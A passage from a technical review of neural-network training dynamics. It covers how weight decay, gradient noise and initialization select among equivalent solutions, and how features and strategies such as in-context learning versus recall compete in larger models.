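Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ therefore changes the representation and leaves the output as it was. Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has to multiply the first input by 4 and pass on the second unchanged. Three of its infinitely many solutions are

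$$\begin{aligned}
\text{balanced:}\quad & W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, & W_2&=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\\
\text{skewed:}\quad & W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, & W_2&=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\\
\text{rotated:}\quad & W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-0.8\\1.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}, & W_2&=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.
\end{aligned}$$

| Version | Hidden point for input (1, 0) | Hidden point for input (0, 1) | Angle between them | Sum of squared weights |
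|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 10 |
| Skewed | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | 15 |
| Rotated | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 90° | 10 |

Weight decay favours the balanced and rotated versions over the skewed one. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is 10, twice the sum of the singular values 4 and 1, and every solution that reaches it is a rotation or reflection of the balanced version. Rotations and reflections preserve the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them, so weight decay determines these. It doesn't determine which inputs each neuron responds to, since each neuron responds to one input in the balanced version and to both in the rotated version.

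A ReLU between the layers removes much of this freedom, because a general Q no longer cancels. The remaining options are to reorder the neurons, or to rescale or copy them as described earlier. Standard transformer attention keeps the full freedom, because two of its weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product.

### Which solutions tie the representation to the task

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights that minimise the squared error of a two-layer linear network, provided its hidden layer is wide enough not to be a bottleneck. They compared representations by the inner products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs, which rotations leave unchanged. With X for the matrix of training inputs, their four types of solution are:

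| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Inner products between hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Least representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | The training data determine them |
| Least weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | The training data determine them |

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom the first two types leave by using a task in which a network assigns items to places in a hierarchy, and choosing exact solutions whose hidden points form the outline of an elephant. Solutions with the least representation norm had similar hidden vectors for items close together in the hierarchy, while those with the least weight norm reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. These last two types are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

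Robustness to noise can also restrict the representation, depending on whether the noise is in the inputs or the weights. Noise in the inputs raises the expected loss in proportion to ‖W₂W₁‖², which is the same for all three versions in the example. Noise in the weights, suitably scaled, raises it in proportion to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so the most robust solutions are those with the least representation norm. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every weight adds about 0.2 to the squared error, summed over the two inputs, in the balanced and rotated versions and about 0.3 in the skewed one. Good performance on new data cannot restrict the representation in this way, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁.

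Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits from small starting weights. They could reshape the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added neurons with no outgoing weights, none of which changes the output. After these changes, noise in the weights raised the test error faster than in the original networks, though less so with duplication because the copies' errors partly averaged out.

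These results matter when comparing networks by their hidden activity. When Braun and colleagues moved the weights at random among exact solutions, a linear decoder fitted to the initial representation soon failed, although the network's output never changed. Their analysis covers which solutions exist and how robust each is, but not which ones training reaches.

### How gradient noise selects a solution

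Gradient flow without weight decay never changes the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, which is the matrix form of the constant difference a² − b² in the growth of a single mode. This matrix has entries as large as 5 for the skewed version, so gradient flow from weights near zero cannot reach the skewed version. When the starting weights are larger, the end point depends on their values.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes finite steps on random batches of examples, does not conserve this matrix. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, approximate its behaviour by gradient flow on a modified loss,

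$$F=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla \ell_B\|^2 ,$$

where η is the step size and ℓ_B is the loss on a random batch B. The extra term makes up for the leading difference between one finite step and gradient flow over the same time. Among solutions with equal loss L, training should therefore drift towards those with the smallest batch gradients. Ziyin and colleagues call F the entropic loss.

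In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a simple task, training a network to output its input. The network computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix, so each layer adds something to its input. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, but so does any pair of layers A₁ = I + W₁ and A₂ = I + W₂ with A₂A₁ = I. They added random errors to the labels so that the batch gradients don't vanish even at an exact solution.

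With one input and one output, the average squared gradient on a single example is 4(a² + 1/a²), where a is the first layer's multiplier. It is 17 at a = 2 and has a minimum of 8 at a = 1 and a = −1. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached a solution and then drifted slowly to one of these two points, depending on the starting weights.

With more dimensions, the extra term at an exact solution is proportional to

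$$\operatorname{tr}(A_1^{\top}A_1)+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma\,(A_1^{\top}A_1)^{-1}\big),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the label errors. The minimum is at A₁ᵀA₁ = Σ^{1/2}. If the errors are independent and equally large in every direction, A₁ must be orthogonal, which means a rotation or reflection. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, label errors independent of the inputs, and steps small enough for the network to stay close to exact solutions.

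Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16 dimensions from 16 random seeds for two million steps each. Without weight decay, the layers ended close to orthogonal matrices that varied between runs. With a weight decay of 0.01, they ended close to the identity. Decay can favour the identity over other orthogonal matrices because it penalises W₁ and W₂, the layers' departures from the identity. If it penalised A₁ and A₂ directly, as in a network whose layers don't add their input to their output, every orthogonal pair would have the same penalty.

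When the label errors are larger in some directions than in others, gradient noise and weight decay favour different singular values for A₁. Gradient noise alone makes each singular value the fourth root of the error variance in its direction, so a direction with 16 times the variance gets twice the singular value. Weight decay pulls them towards 1 but never all the way. For a direction with three times the average variance, the formula predicts a singular value of 1.32 without decay and 1.19 with a decay of 0.01, at the step size and batch size of this experiment. The measured values were close to the predictions.

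Training also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, which does not change the functions the network can compute. The products then shrank to zero without weight decay. Each factor multiplies the other's gradient, so the gradient noise disappears only when all the factors are zero.

These results all assume fresh examples at every step, a constant step size and plain SGD. The theory does not yet cover momentum or Adam, and its predictions were less accurate when the input and error covariances had different principal directions.

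### Small starting weights without a penalty or label noise

A ReLU network can also have many exact solutions that differ by more than the order, scale or number of copies of its neurons. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study the network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{\top}x)$$

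with a linear teacher: the correct output is β times the component of x along a fixed direction θ. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, two neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing signs compute a linear function. With only two neurons, one must point along θ and the other along −θ. With four or more, several pairs can point elsewhere, as long as their contributions add up to the teacher's output.

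The labels here contain no errors, so the gradient on every example is zero at every exact solution, and SGD started at one would stay there. In the identity task, gradient noise moved the network from one exact solution to another. It can't do that here, so any tendency to reach some exact solutions rather than others has to come from the path that training takes.

Tsikouras and colleagues prove that small starting weights lead to the solutions aligned with θ. Let ε be a small number that sets both the starting size and the accuracy. With high probability, SGD on one example at a time brings every neuron to within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of θ or −θ, and the output error to order ε. The theorem assumes:

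- inputs from a standard normal distribution and a large enough training set, drawn once;
- a constant step size of order ε³ or smaller, up to logarithmic factors and the effect of the input dimension;
- starting weights so small that |a_j|‖w_j‖ is of order ε⁴ for every neuron;
- at least a quarter of the outgoing weights with each sign;
- no neuron that starts more than 120 degrees from the direction it has to reach.

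While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons hardly affect each other. Averaged over the inputs, fitting the teacher moves each wⱼ towards θ if aⱼ is positive and towards −θ if it is negative, whatever the current angle. This grows only the component of wⱼ along θ, which soon becomes much larger than the perpendicular component. The harder part of the proof shows that the neurons stay aligned as they grow large enough to fit the teacher.

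Alignment still doesn't settle how much of the output each neuron supplies. A second theorem shows that the starting weights decide this, through

$$G_j=\tfrac12\big(|a_j|+s_j\,\theta^{\top}w_j\big),$$

where sⱼ is the sign of aⱼ. Among neurons of the same sign, each one's share is close to Gⱼ² divided by the sum of these squares. Take two neurons that start with incoming and outgoing weights of equal size. If one already points in the right direction and the other is at a right angle to it, they end with 80 and 20 per cent. After alignment, neurons of the same sign grow at almost the same relative rate, so the shares hardly change, like those of equally useful features in the two-layer linear network.

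In a run with 1,000 neurons and 2,000 training examples, every neuron stayed within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of its target direction from step 4,340 onwards, but the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440. Tsikouras and colleagues also ran 20 trials each with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, using 20 input dimensions. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and final shares was at least 0.948 at every width, and the typical error in a share was about 9 per cent.

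A weight penalty would also favour alignment. If all the neurons lay 60 degrees away from their target directions, an exact solution would need at least twice the smallest possible sum of squared weights. But the minimum penalty is the same however the output is divided among aligned neurons of the same sign, so weight decay alone could not determine the division. The theorem covers only this linear target and a finite training time. Tsikouras and colleagues leave open what happens with larger starting weights and more complex targets.

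### Whether weight decay makes representations more alike

Gradient noise might lead different networks to the same representation if it can erase the influence of their starting weights. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that this happens in deep linear networks and argue that weight decay can prevent it. The title refers to a 2024 hypothesis by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation.

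The theorem covers two networks that may have different depths, widths and starting weights. Fixed invertible matrices, which stand for other parts of a larger model, may come before and after the trainable layers, and each network may receive the inputs through its own invertible transformation. Under the theorem's conditions, every hidden layer of one network represents the data in the same way as every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. Both networks must reach a global minimum of the entropic loss in the limit of small steps, with no weight decay. The layers must be wide enough for the task, and the label errors must be independent of the inputs and present in every output direction.

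A small example shows how weight decay changes the outcome. Suppose a two-layer network reproduces two uncorrelated features of equal variance, with equally large label errors. A second network has the same target but receives the second feature multiplied by 4. Gradient noise balances the sizes of the two layers' gradients. This balance accounts for the input scale, so both networks represent the two features equally strongly. Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights instead. The second network then undoes the factor of 4 by dividing by 2 in each layer, so its hidden layer represents the second feature twice as strongly as the first. The first network still represents both features equally strongly.

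Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Under gradient flow without weight decay, two runs from independent random starting weights almost surely end with different distances between the hidden points, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, all the best solutions for a given training set have the same distances.

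The size of the effect depends on the imbalance between the layers at the start. If the first layer's squared weight exceeds the second's by 1.5 along some direction, and the product of the two weights must be 1, the first layer's squared weight ends at 2. With the opposite imbalance, it ends at 0.5, so squared distances along that direction differ by a factor of four between the two runs. Weight decay removes this difference by removing the imbalance.

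The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Shi and colleagues compare decay with gradient flow, in networks that receive the data in the same form. Ziyin and Chuang compare decay with gradient noise, in networks that may receive the data in different forms. For two-layer linear networks that reach the relevant minimum, the results fit together as follows:

| Training | Both networks receive the same inputs | Each receives its own transformation of the inputs |
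|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, no decay | Representations depend on the starting weights | Representations depend on the starting weights |
| Weight decay, no gradient noise | Same representation, up to rotation | Representations generally differ |
| Gradient noise, no decay | Same representation, up to rotation and scale | Same representation, up to rotation and scale |

Real training usually combines noise and weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues show that the network then settles between balanced gradients and balanced weights, at a point that depends on the step size and the strength of decay. Ziyin and Chuang predict that, even with noise alone, the two networks' representations will not agree if the networks have to produce differently transformed labels, or if their inputs contain different information that the task requires.

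Experiments partly support both views. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of digits, and every layer of one network became aligned with every layer of the other, in both linear and tanh networks. Another experiment supported their prediction that weight decay prevents this alignment. However, Ziyin and Chuang cite a similarity of only about 0.2 for large pretrained models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Shi and colleagues confirmed their main predictions in linear autoencoders, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

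## Features and strategies that compete in larger models

Researchers usually study competition in larger models by putting the competing features or strategies into the training data, because nobody has a list of candidate features, like the circles in modular addition, for photographs or ordinary text.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature linear network, the feature that fitted the target first left little error for the other one to reduce. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named a similar effect in classifiers "gradient starvation". In its simplified model, every example contains the first feature and only some contain the second. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

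Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a theory of the effect for the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the two classes have the labels y = 1 and y = −1, and that the network's output is f. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and its gradient with respect to any weight contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}} .$$

This factor is 0.5 when the output is zero and 0.0067 when yf = 5. Once one feature has raised yf to 5, the example's gradient for all its other features is about 75 times weaker, however useful they are.

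Their theorem assumes lazy training. They call a feature strong if small weights are enough to produce a large response to it. For two features that overlap slightly in the training examples, they prove that strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the minimum of the loss plus a weight penalty. That minimum is the same whichever feature the network learns first, so starvation can be more than a delay in learning the weaker feature. Weight decay may even contribute to starvation, because the stronger feature needs smaller weights to produce the same response.

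In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 ReLU neurons to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Training longer, adding weight decay and switching to Adam did not bring back the curved boundary.

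They then replaced the weight penalty with a penalty on the outputs, $(\lambda/2)f^2$ for each example, so very confident answers raise the loss. With λ = 0.01, the loss on an example is lowest at yf ≈ 3.4, and bringing every example to that value usually takes more than one feature.

One test of this penalty used coloured images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. The network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 per cent on the test images, and the one trained with the penalty scored 68.4 per cent. On coloured images without a digit, both networks scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned to use colour. The penalised network had also learned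 the shapes, and it was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh colour.

A variant of the penalty also worked on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, when it was trained to distinguish blond from dark hair. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40 to 83 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. The rarest group, blond men, made up 0.85 per cent of the training photographs.

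These experiments change the gradient by changing the loss, so they test the mechanism more directly than observing which features a network learns. However, the new penalty also replaces weight decay, so the experiments do not isolate the mechanism completely. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for the coloured digits using the test images, which they warn is not possible in general.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) overcame misleading correlations in simple settings by forcing networks to learn diverse features. In language modelling, however, groups of models trained to differ from one another predicted unfamiliar text no better than random groups.

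### Easy and hard features

A network can also learn two features fully and still represent them unequally. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied features that predicted the labels equally well and found that the easier ones took up more of the representation.

Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several features of the same input, so each network had to learn all of them. The features varied in complexity, and a network would naturally compute one of the hard ones by first adding up four binary values. Even after learning every feature, the networks represented some more strongly than others. This bias depended on how complex a feature was, when the network had learned it, how common it was in the data and where it came in the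 output sequence.

Simple features are usually learned first, so their larger share could come from their head start. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one. The gap between the two narrowed but did not close, so a head start explains only part of the bias. The test changed the starting weights, but not the gradients or weight decay. Another part of the bias may come from the features themselves, because all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several that are not.

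Because of this bias, researchers who infer what a network computes from the largest patterns in its activity may overlook a hard feature that the network uses just as reliably. According to *Representation biases*, other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

### Copying from the prompt or recalling from the weights

A language model can answer a question by using examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or by recalling information stored in its weights (in-weights learning). In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that either strategy could solve.

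Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the transformer had to predict. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. There were 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. The standard transformer had 12 layers and an embedding of 64 numbers.

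To test for copying, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels in the prompt with 0 and 1 at random, which made the memorised labels useless. To test for recall, they left the matching character out of the prompt. They trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as Stephanie Chan and colleagues had with the same settings. Accuracy on the copying test rose and then disappeared, while accuracy on the recall test slowly improved and the training loss kept falling.

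Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading of in-context learning, but using more characters or a wider embedding slowed it. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA language models, in eight data sets. In-context learning again faded whenever it had appeared, but with one set of random starting weights it never appeared. They left a systematic study of the starting weights to later work, but the experiments described earlier showed that the scale of those weights can affect whether transformers compose instructions or copy answers.

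### Weight decay and the fading of in-context learning

Singh and colleagues then added the squared weights to the loss, which was coupled weight decay because they trained with Adam. Stronger decay slowed the fading, and at suitable strengths in-context learning lasted until the end of training. At some of these strengths, recall appeared and then faded instead. When the decay coefficient was above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and recall never developed, probably because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn well.

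Singh and colleagues conclude, by an argument from circuit efficiency, that copying from the prompt needs smaller weights than recalling memorised answers. Without weight decay, a network moves towards memorised answers, which is the opposite direction to grokking. Weight decay can prevent this shift.

The experiment directly manipulates weight decay, but it doesn't prove that efficiency explains the result. The network has to store labels for 32,000 drawings, and the weights for any one character may receive only small or infrequent gradients. Coupled decay shrinks such weights especially hard, so it could hold back recall even if recall were the more efficient strategy. Repeating the experiment with decoupled decay would help separate these explanations, as would measuring the weights each strategy needs to reach the same scores.

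Singh and colleagues also applied decay to one part of the model at a time. Decay on the attention layers alone did not stop the fading, but decay on the layers of ordinary neurons, or on the network that processes the images, reduced it. Earlier studies had found that transformers store much of their factual information in the layers of ordinary neurons, so this result supports the idea that decay preserves copying by weakening recall.

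The effect of width also suggests that the strategies compete. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, a wider embedding consistently helped recall but not copying. If the strategies did not interact, better recall would not explain why copying lasts longer in wider networks. Singh and colleagues suggest that a wider network has enough capacity for both, although they did not measure how the strategies shared it.

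### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined why in-context learning appears at all if it does not last. They studied a transformer with two attention layers and no layers of ordinary neurons, using 12,800 characters and only two labelled images in each prompt.

The strategy that replaced copying relied on both recall and the prompt. The network had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it gave the right answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. When Singh and colleagues removed the correct label from the prompt, accuracy was barely above chance.

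Both strategies used the second layer in nearly the same way, to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they used the first layer differently. During in-context learning, the first layer attached each image to the label that followed it. Later, its attention at each label stayed on that label. Singh and colleagues took networks saved at different points in training and replaced their second layers with the one from the end of training. Networks saved after the first stage of training behaved almost as they had before the swap, so the change of strategy must have come from the first layer.

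The shared layer also explains why copying appears. A new network learned very slowly on data with new random labels in every prompt, a task that only copying could solve. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer from the standard run and kept that layer fixed.

That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on data that copying could not solve. Layers saved between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences into training still made copying possible, but layers saved earlier or later did not. The network had to learn part of the recall strategy before its second layer could help with copying. If recall was already fully developed when they switched to the standard data, copying never appeared.

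They summarised these interactions in a small model with four vectors:

$$\mathcal L=\Big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\Big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\|a\otimes d\|^2 .$$

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and the stars mark the values to be learned. The vector a stands for the first layer's part in copying, d for its part in recall, and b and c for the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d. If μ is positive, only recall can bring the loss to zero.

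The gradient on d depends on the sizes of b and c, so learning to copy also helps the network learn recall. In the two-feature linear network, by contrast, the features affected each other only through the remaining error. Singh and colleagues used 20 entries for a and 160 for d, which makes recall slower to learn. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, copying appeared first and then vanished, but it stayed when μ = 0.

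This suggested that copying would last if it could solve the task as well as recall could. In the standard data, the matching image in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, copying persisted in the two-layer network. In a 12-layer network, it showed no sign of fading by the end of the run, although even with the standard data it had not faded completely by then. These experiments changed the training data and parts of the network directly, so they are good evidence for the shared layer, but they do not separately test the effect of gradient size or weight decay.

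### Why small models forget rare tasks

The strategies in these experiments competed to solve the same examples. A language model also has to learn many tasks, some of them rare in its training text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how such tasks compete, first in a linear model and then in language models.

In the linear model, 32 tasks share a layer of N neurons. Task k appears with probability $\pi_k$, and its features have strengths $\lambda_{k,1},\lambda_{k,2},\dots$ in decreasing order. Huang and colleagues prove that the best solution encodes the N features with the largest values of

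$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}.$$

This resembles Saxe and colleagues' result that a linear network with N hidden neurons keeps the N strongest modes, except that frequency also matters. For example, suppose two tasks each have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and one task makes up 95 per cent of the data. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a value of 0.05. A network with four neurons uses all of them for the common task, so the rare task gets a neuron only if the network has at least five.

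Huang and colleagues also describe how a small network loses what it has learned. Imagine a single neuron whose weights point at a small angle θ away from the direction that suits the common task, towards the one that suits the rare task. After G steps of size η on the common task, the angle is about

$$\theta_G\approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0 .$$

With η = 0.01, about 14 per cent of the angle remains after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. If the next rare example comes later than that, the neuron starts again.

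In a wider network, the gradient from the common tasks shrinks once the network has learned them, so they stop overwriting the rare task. Huang and colleagues prove that this gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the common-task signal that the network has not yet captured. The vanishing gradient helps here because the rare task has its own examples and its own gradient, whereas in gradient starvation it is harmful because the neglected feature belongs to the same examples as the learned one.

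One experiment tested retention by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting many of its examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task each time and lost it before its examples appeared again. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it. In a separate check, training narrow networks ten times as long did not help them learn the tasks they had failed to learn before.

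In the narrowest networks, the best solution for the whole mixture leaves out the rare task, and the gradients lead towards that solution, so forgetting the task is not a failure of training. The effect of the gap is more informative at widths where the rare task fits, because timing can prevent those networks from learning something they have room for.

### Two artificial tasks in ordinary text

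Huang and colleagues then trained language models of the open OLMo design, ranging from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The width of the hidden layers rose from 64 to 4,096 units. They trained each model for about 50,000 steps on text from Dolma, a public collection, using up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They mixed two tasks into this text that it was unlikely to contain already. They chose 100 tokens at random and secretly assigned them the numbers from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens came before a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the other task, the third token stood for the sum of the two numbers modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and they kept half for testing. They varied the rate from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a model trained on only about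 5,000 examples in all, or each training pair about once.

Larger models learned the tasks from fewer task examples per batch than smaller ones, and they answered unseen pairs correctly. In modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only with more task examples per batch. On the comparison task, with about 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had nearly the same task loss when compared at the point where they predicted ordinary text equally well. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another while the larger ones continued to improve.

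In both tasks, larger models and models that saw the task more often also developed the relevant features sooner. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the activity that put the 100 tokens in order. When they replaced the activity along this direction with its value from another example, the answer changed as expected in 96 per cent of cases. For modular addition, they counted the Fourier frequencies in each layer and added up the counts. This sum can count the same frequency more than once, so it does not show how many different frequencies a model uses.

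They also repeated the retention test on the comparison task, adding N examples every N batches, with N ranging from 1 to 100. The average was always one added example per batch, but the task loss was higher when the gaps between additions were long.

Finally, they measured how the gradients of the comparison task and of ordinary text interact, in runs with 100 task examples every 100 batches. For the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients, they compared gradient directions with the task's average gradient over all 10,000 pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions.

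| Model size | Whole batch with task examples, compared with the task gradient | Ordinary text alone, compared with the task gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Fluctuates widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the low cosines for ordinary text in the larger models as reduced interference. But a positive cosine means that a step on ordinary text also lowers the task loss, so the average of 0.10 in the smallest of these models does not by itself indicate overwriting. The large fluctuations are better evidence of it because they can obscure the task's own signal.

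Some of the difference may come from the number of weights per neuron. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$. A first-layer neuron receives 192 inputs in the 20-million model and 2,048 in the 1-billion model. If the comparison used the same number of neurons in both, chance alone would make the cosines about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model. The lower cosines in the larger model would still reduce interference, but they would not require the common tasks to have run out of gradient.

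All the models also used the same initial step size, which may not have suited every width equally well. Huang and colleagues say their account complements explanations based on what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They suggest that showing a small model a rare task more often may take fewer resources than training a larger model.

### What the experiments manipulated

Huang and colleagues varied how often a task appears, which changed the strength of its average gradient but also the number of examples. They measured the interference between gradients but did not manipulate it, and they report no experiment that varies weight decay.

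| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Gradient strength | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues, output penalty | The loss | Changed through the loss | Replaced by the new penalty |
| Training on the hard feature first, described in *Representation biases* | The starting weights | Not changed separately | Not changed separately |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | The strength of decay and the layers it affects | Not changed separately | Changed directly |
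| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | The data and the second layer | Not changed separately | Not changed separately |
| Huang and colleagues, task frequency | How often a task appears | Changed on average | Not changed |
| Huang and colleagues, gradient directions | Model size | Measured only | Not changed |

A more direct test of overwriting would be to train a small OLMo model while removing the part of each ordinary-text gradient that works against the rare task. Methods for training on several tasks at once already make this kind of correction. If the model learned the rare task with its examples appearing just as often as before, interference would be the cause. If it still failed, limited capacity would be the more likely explanation.
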